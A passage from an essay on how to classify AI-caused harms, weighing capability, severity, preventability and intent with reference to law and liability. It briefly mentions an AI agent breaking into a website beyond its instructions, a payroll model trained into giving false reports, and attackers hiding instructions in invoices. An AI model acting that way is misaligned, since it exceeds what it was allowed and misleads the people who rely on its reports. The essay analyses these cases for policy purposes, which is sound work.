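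Other remedies address only one kind of harm. Better grading during training, for example, would make the payroll model more honest but do little against a gang.

### Three other ways to sort

One alternative is to sort harms by the capability behind them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has a category for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons development, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. China took a similar approach in October 2026 when it proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, according to InternetUA.

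This approach lets a government act before anyone has been harmed, and it avoids arguments about what an agent intended. But it fits the biologist and the payroll manager badly, because a *lack* of capability contributed to both cases. It also treats the hospital's security team and the gang alike, since both want a model that can find weaknesses.

Governments could also sort harms by severity. The OECD framework already has a scale that runs from "hazard" to "disaster", and the EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Sorting by severity is the best way to decide which victims need help first, and it treats losses of the same size the same way.

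Classifying incidents by severity doesn't show what caused them. If a gang and an AI agent acting outside its instructions each shut down a hospital for a day, the two incidents get the same score but need different responses. A near miss gets a low score even if it reveals a fault in a model with millions of users. It is also hard to classify risks without considering intent. Qiao and colleagues sort risks by their impact, but they define the first of their five groups, "Misuse and Criminal Risks", partly by malicious use.

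The most promising alternative is to ask who could have prevented the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) applies a related idea to AI, classifying 202 privacy and ethical incidents by features including their causes and the parties responsible. Qiao and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility according to each party's "actual control" over models, permissions and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond.

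This approach works well for the five cases. The laboratory could have tested the biologist's sample, and the travel agency could have kept its agent away from the passport scans. The open-weight developer could have filtered its data before publication, and the developer of the payroll model could have graded it differently. The restaurant owner shares responsibility with the agent's developer.

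Several parties could usually have prevented a harm, and each has a reason to blame the others. Casper and Mindermann find that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, the companies that use agents, cloud providers and open-source communities, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it was. A hospital that postponed its updates could have prevented a gang's attack by installing them, but it would be perverse to blame the hospital more than the gang.

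### The case for keeping intent

Criminal law gives the strongest reason to keep intent in the classification. The Budapest Convention requires states to criminalise unauthorised access to a computer "when committed intentionally". In the UK, the basic hacking offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. These rules clearly cover a gang that tells a model to break into a hospital's computers, but not a restaurant owner who had no idea what her AI agent was doing. Few people would want to send her to prison.

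Intent also allows the police to act before any harm occurs. Someone who tries to make a biological weapon and fails has usually committed a crime, even though the attempt caused no harm. Sorting cases by severity of harm would put this one near the bottom.

Intent also affects deterrence. A high enough chance of arrest may deter a criminal, but it has no effect on a faulty model. Criminals also adapt. An attacker who can no longer hide instructions in invoices may hide them in hotel bookings instead, whereas a developer that fixes the payroll model's grading can expect that fault to become rarer. Defenders therefore need to know whether a fault or an attacker is causing the harm.

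Liability is a weaker argument, because courts can often award compensation without proof of intent. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a person injured by a defective product does not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability just because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not help people harmed by some altered models.

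Intent still affects who pays for harm and how much. Insurers generally refuse to cover harm a policyholder caused on purpose, and courts in some countries award extra damages for malice.

Police, courts and insurers have good reasons to record intent, but those reasons don't require only two categories. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which influenced criminal law in many US states, distinguishes four levels of blame. A person may cause harm purposely, knowingly (aware that harm is practically certain), recklessly (ignoring a serious risk they are aware of) or negligently (overlooking a serious risk they should have noticed).

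The phrase "deliberate or unintentional" leaves little room for the levels of fault in between, where several of the hard cases belong. A developer that publishes an open-weight model despite clear signs that criminals will use it may be reckless. The same may be true of a company that keeps rewarding false reports, or a restaurant owner who says "whatever it takes" after the agent has already broken into one website. None of them wants the harm, but the threat of fines or lawsuits could change what they do, whereas it could not prevent an accident that nobody could have foreseen.
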